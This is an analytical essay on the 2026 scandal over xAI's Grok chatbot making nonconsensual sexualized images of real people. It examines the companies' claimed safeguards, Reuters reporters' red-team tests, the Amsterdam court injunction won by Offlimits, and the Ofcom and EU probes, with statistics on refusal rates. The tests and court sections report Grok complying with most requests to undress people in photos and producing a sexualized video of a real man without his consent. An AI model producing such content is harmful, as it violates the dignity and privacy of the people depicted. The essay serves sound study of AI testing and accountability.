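A company accused of a safety failure often replies that it has fixed the problem, and the authority judging that reply may have only a few new examples as evidence against it. This happened in 2026 with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. Users had been using Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexualized images without the consent of the people pictured. X and xAI announced restrictions, but reporters and a Dutch foundation then obtained more such images.

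### What the companies claimed to have fixed

Around December 29, 2025, Musk announced that X users could use Grok to edit images there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images posted on X over the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites this estimate and describes most of the restrictions that followed. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) and Storey's *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue* give more detail on the January 9 and 14 restrictions.

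| Date in 2026 | Claimed restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Stronger safeguards against sexualized images of children | Grok inside X, and grok.com |
| January 9 | Only paying users can create images | X, but not the standalone Grok app |
| January 14 | No editing of real people into revealing clothing | The Grok account on X |
| About January 14 | No such images of real people in countries where they are illegal | The Grok account, and Grok inside X |
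| January 20 | Stronger safeguards against images of real people in revealing clothing, worldwide | Grok inside X, grok.com, and the Grok account |

The January 9 restriction reduced the number of people who could ask for an image, but it didn't make Grok any more likely to refuse. The number of sexualized images could therefore fall sharply while the refusal rate stayed the same. The companies later told the Dutch court that requiring a subscription also ended anonymous use, which might deter some people but isn't a refusal either.

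The other restrictions cover different products, so a tester has to record which product each image came from. A forbidden image from the standalone app doesn't contradict a statement about the Grok account on X.

The format matters too. X's statement of January 14 was about editing images. The Amsterdam District Court quotes a Guardian article from two days later, which reported that the newspaper could still turn photographs of clothed women into short sexualized videos and post them publicly on X. A filter that checks edited photographs might not check videos. X could have argued that its statement was literally true, but few readers would have expected it to exclude videos.

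### Two rounds of tests by reporters

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain ran the largest published test of Grok's restrictions. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* on February 3, 2026, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the counts. The reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. They invented scenarios in which the person in the photograph had not consented, which let them test Grok's refusals without using pictures of strangers.

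| Dates | Prompts | Sexualized images produced | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70% to 90% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% | 53% to 80% |

The intervals assume that the prompts were independent, but at least one reporter made further requests in a conversation where Grok had already complied, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

The second round can show whether the safeguards of January 20 worked, but the first can't, because it began on the day of X's announcement and ended before January 20. The reporters had asked the companies for comment on their findings five days before the second round, so X and xAI had some warning.

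Chance alone could explain the fall from 82% to 67% after the new safeguards, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points worse to 31 points better. The prompts may also have differed between rounds, and the companies didn't answer when the reporters asked what they had changed. If the reporters had sent the same prompts with the same photographs both times, they could have counted how many results changed in each direction, as Kadadekar did with batching.

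Grok failed to produce a sexualized image for 24 of the 98 prompts, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In the other 17, it gave no response, returned a generic error or made pictures of different people who seemed to be AI-generated. The refusal rate is 24% if all 24 cases count as refusals and 7% if only the seven do. The higher figure is what matters for the people in the photographs, who are better off whatever the reason. But only the seven cases clearly support a claim that xAI has taught Grok to recognize and decline such requests, because an error message may come from an overloaded server.

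The reporters also told Grok in some cases that the person was especially vulnerable. In the first round, 31 of the 45 successful prompts included such a warning, so warnings often failed to stop Grok. The article doesn't say how many of the ten unsuccessful prompts included one, so we can't tell whether warnings had any effect. If all ten did, Grok complied with 31 of 41 prompts with a warning (76%) and all 14 without. If none did, it complied with all 31 prompts with a warning and 14 of 24 without (58%).

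For comparison, the reporters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all declined to produce any images. These refusals show that current systems could recognize such requests. They don't establish how reliably the three systems refuse, because the article doesn't give the number of prompts each received.

### When a few failures refute "rarely"

The second round is strong evidence against the claim that Grok *rarely* complied with requests like the reporters', since even the low end of the interval is above half. But a company could use "rarely" to mean a small share of all requests. Suppose that Grok received 10 million image requests a day, that one in 10,000 was of this kind, and that it complied with two-thirds of those. It would make about 670 such images a day, yet more than 99.99% of all requests would not produce one. Both figures could be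 accurate, so the claim means little until the company says whether it is counting all requests or only those of this kind.

The reporters found so many failures that statistical analysis hardly matters, but it would matter a lot if they had found fewer. Suppose a company claims that its model complies with at most 1% of a certain kind of request, and an outsider runs 43 independent tests. The table shows how likely different results are if the true compliance rate is exactly 1%.

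| Failures in 43 tests | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 35% |
| At least 2 | 7% |
| At least 3 | 0.9% |

One failure would be quite compatible with the claim, but three would be strong evidence against it. As in *Concord*, this reasoning holds only if the tester reports every attempt.

Even if the model had refused all 43 prompts, the test wouldn't have confirmed the claim, because the 95% upper bound on the compliance rate would still have been 6.7%.

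### A categorical denial in Amsterdam

On February 4, Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, demanded that xAI and X stop Grok from generating nonconsensual undressing images and child sexual abuse material. It got no reply at first and went to court. The companies' lawyers answered on March 6, less than a week before the hearing, and "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok's current image function permitted either kind of content.

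The two sides met on March 9. Offlimits told the lawyers that its tests could still produce such content, but gave no details. In a letter the same day, the lawyers asked for the account and tool Offlimits had used, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. The requests were reasonable because the companies' restrictions varied by product and date, and they couldn't investigate a failure without knowing where it happened. After the meeting, Offlimits generated new examples and sent some of them to the companies on March 11, the day before the hearing.

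One was a sexualized video that Grok had made from a photograph of a real man. Offlimits said that Grok never checked whether he had consented, and the companies did not dispute this. In its ruling of March 26, the Amsterdam District Court provisionally found that the video breached the man's rights under European data protection law. The court considered it plausible that people could still use Grok to make such images, and noted that the video dated from the same day the companies had repeated their denial.

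The judge did not ask how many attempts the video had taken. She didn't need to, because X and xAI had denied that Grok could do this at all, and one confirmed example was enough to disprove that. If they had claimed only that Grok almost always refused, a single video, with no record of how many attempts it took, would have been very weak evidence against them.

The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that Grok inside X had refused. The judge found that this didn't remove the doubt. She was right, although the ruling doesn't discuss the statistics. If Grok complied with a prompt 30% of the time, it would refuse a single repeat 70% of the time. It would refuse all of ten repeats only about 3% of the time, so ten refusals would have been much more persuasive. Even then, the result would cover only Grok inside X, while Offlimits complained about free and paid Grok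 accounts in general. A later refusal also can't show what the system would have done on March 9 if the company may have changed a filter since.

The companies could have given a better answer by using the account details to find the original session in their own records and checking whether a safeguard had failed or had never applied to that route. They could then have repaired the fault, tested the same kind of request many times on every route with new photographs and wording, and reported all the results.

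### Gaps in the companies' own evidence

The companies also contradicted themselves by claiming that their safeguards made it impossible to generate child sexual abuse material while arguing that a 100% guarantee was technically impossible. The Amsterdam District Court noticed this and also asked why the measures of January 4 and 20 apparently did not cover the standalone app.

The companies had not tested prompts that specified an age under 18, because doing so is prohibited. A company can't be expected to commit a crime to check its filter, but the judge considered the lack of testing inconsistent with a categorical assurance, and I don't see a good answer to that. A company that can't run a test has to describe what it does know. If the law allows, it might be able to disconnect the image generator, show that its input filter rejects such requests, and then claim only that the filter rejected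 a stated number of them.

Offlimits' evidence on this second kind of content was weaker. It submitted generated images of a fictional girl whom it described as about 14. The judge found one of them clearly sexualized but could not establish that the figure was a minor, and left the image's legal status open. The judge still treated the images as a reason to doubt the safeguards. That seems fair for an interim ruling, but the images don't prove that Grok had produced illegal material. A test that measures a refusal rate would need a separate label for a response like this, because counting it as a failure or a success would decide a question the court left open.

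The standard of proof helped Offlimits, which had to show only reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked. The companies then failed to remove that doubt. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) describes the order as a preliminary injunction and one of the first times a judge has weighed in on xAI's responsibility for such tools. A court deciding the case in full could require more from both sides.

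The companies also argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool, much as Anthropic argues that whoever writes a prompt is responsible for the resulting lyrics. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is liable for them.

### An order with no permitted failure rate

The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse material there. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while Grok breaches the order. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it fails to comply, up to €10 million.

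As worded, the order allows no failures, so a low failure rate might not protect xAI. Suppose Dutch users tried 1,000 times a day to get such images and Grok complied with one attempt in 10,000. It would fail at least once on about 10% of days, or roughly 35 days a year. With 10,000 attempts a day, it would fail on 63% of days. A refusal rate of 99.99% would be an excellent score in a system card, but it could still lead to repeated penalties under this order.

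The judge responded that the companies would owe nothing if unlawful images really were impossible, as they claimed. This is a good reply to a company that denies any failure, but it doesn't answer the technical objection. A company that had admitted to a small failure rate from the start could still say that the order demands something no filter can deliver, and it might have had a stronger case for a narrower order or a lower penalty.

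### Ofcom and the European Commission

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its investigation on January 12, two days before X announced its restriction on editing pictures of real people. Storey reports that the regulator called the restriction "a welcome development" but kept investigating what had gone wrong. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers whether X *has failed* to comply with its duties as well as whether it *is failing*, and a filter added in January can't change whether X had properly assessed the risks in December.

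Those duties require X to carry out a suitable risk assessment, take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering illegal content, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. A service that never assessed the risk could be in breach even if it had no known failures. A few images that get through do not automatically prove a breach, so fresh examples are a reason to examine the safeguards. The decisive evidence is more likely to be in the company's records. Ofcom can use its formal powers to demand information on how many requests the safeguards stopped and how many they missed, which reporters can't find out.

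On October 14, Ofcom narrowed the investigation. It had discovered that, under specific conditions, accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography on X that was meant only for adults. X changed its system immediately, and Ofcom stopped pursuing that part of the case without making findings. Ofcom states that this problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation, so dropping it does not mean Ofcom accepted the Grok fix. Ofcom is still examining X's duties on illegal content and, as of that update, had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law.

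After X announced changes in January, the European Commission also promised to assess them carefully. Twelve days after the announcement, it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that is separate from the AI Act. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform in the EU.

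A document written before the scandal may be better evidence on that question than a test run after it. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok as a risk. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" that its controls were managing. X couldn't have tested the new editing feature in a report written before late December 2025, but it could have considered the risks of a chatbot already connected to the platform.

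Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok in these reports because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. The Commission has yet to accept or reject this reading of the law, and on December 3 she still described the outcome of the investigation as undecided. She also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and a lawsuit alleging that xAI failed to use industry-standard guardrails.

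The Irish Examiner reports that a law professor said the US Federal Trade Commission could pursue xAI for unfair or deceptive practices, though he thought a state was more likely to act. A deception case would center on the company's wording. X's statement that it had stopped "the Grok account" from making certain edits could be true of that account and still mislead someone who took it to cover every version of Grok.
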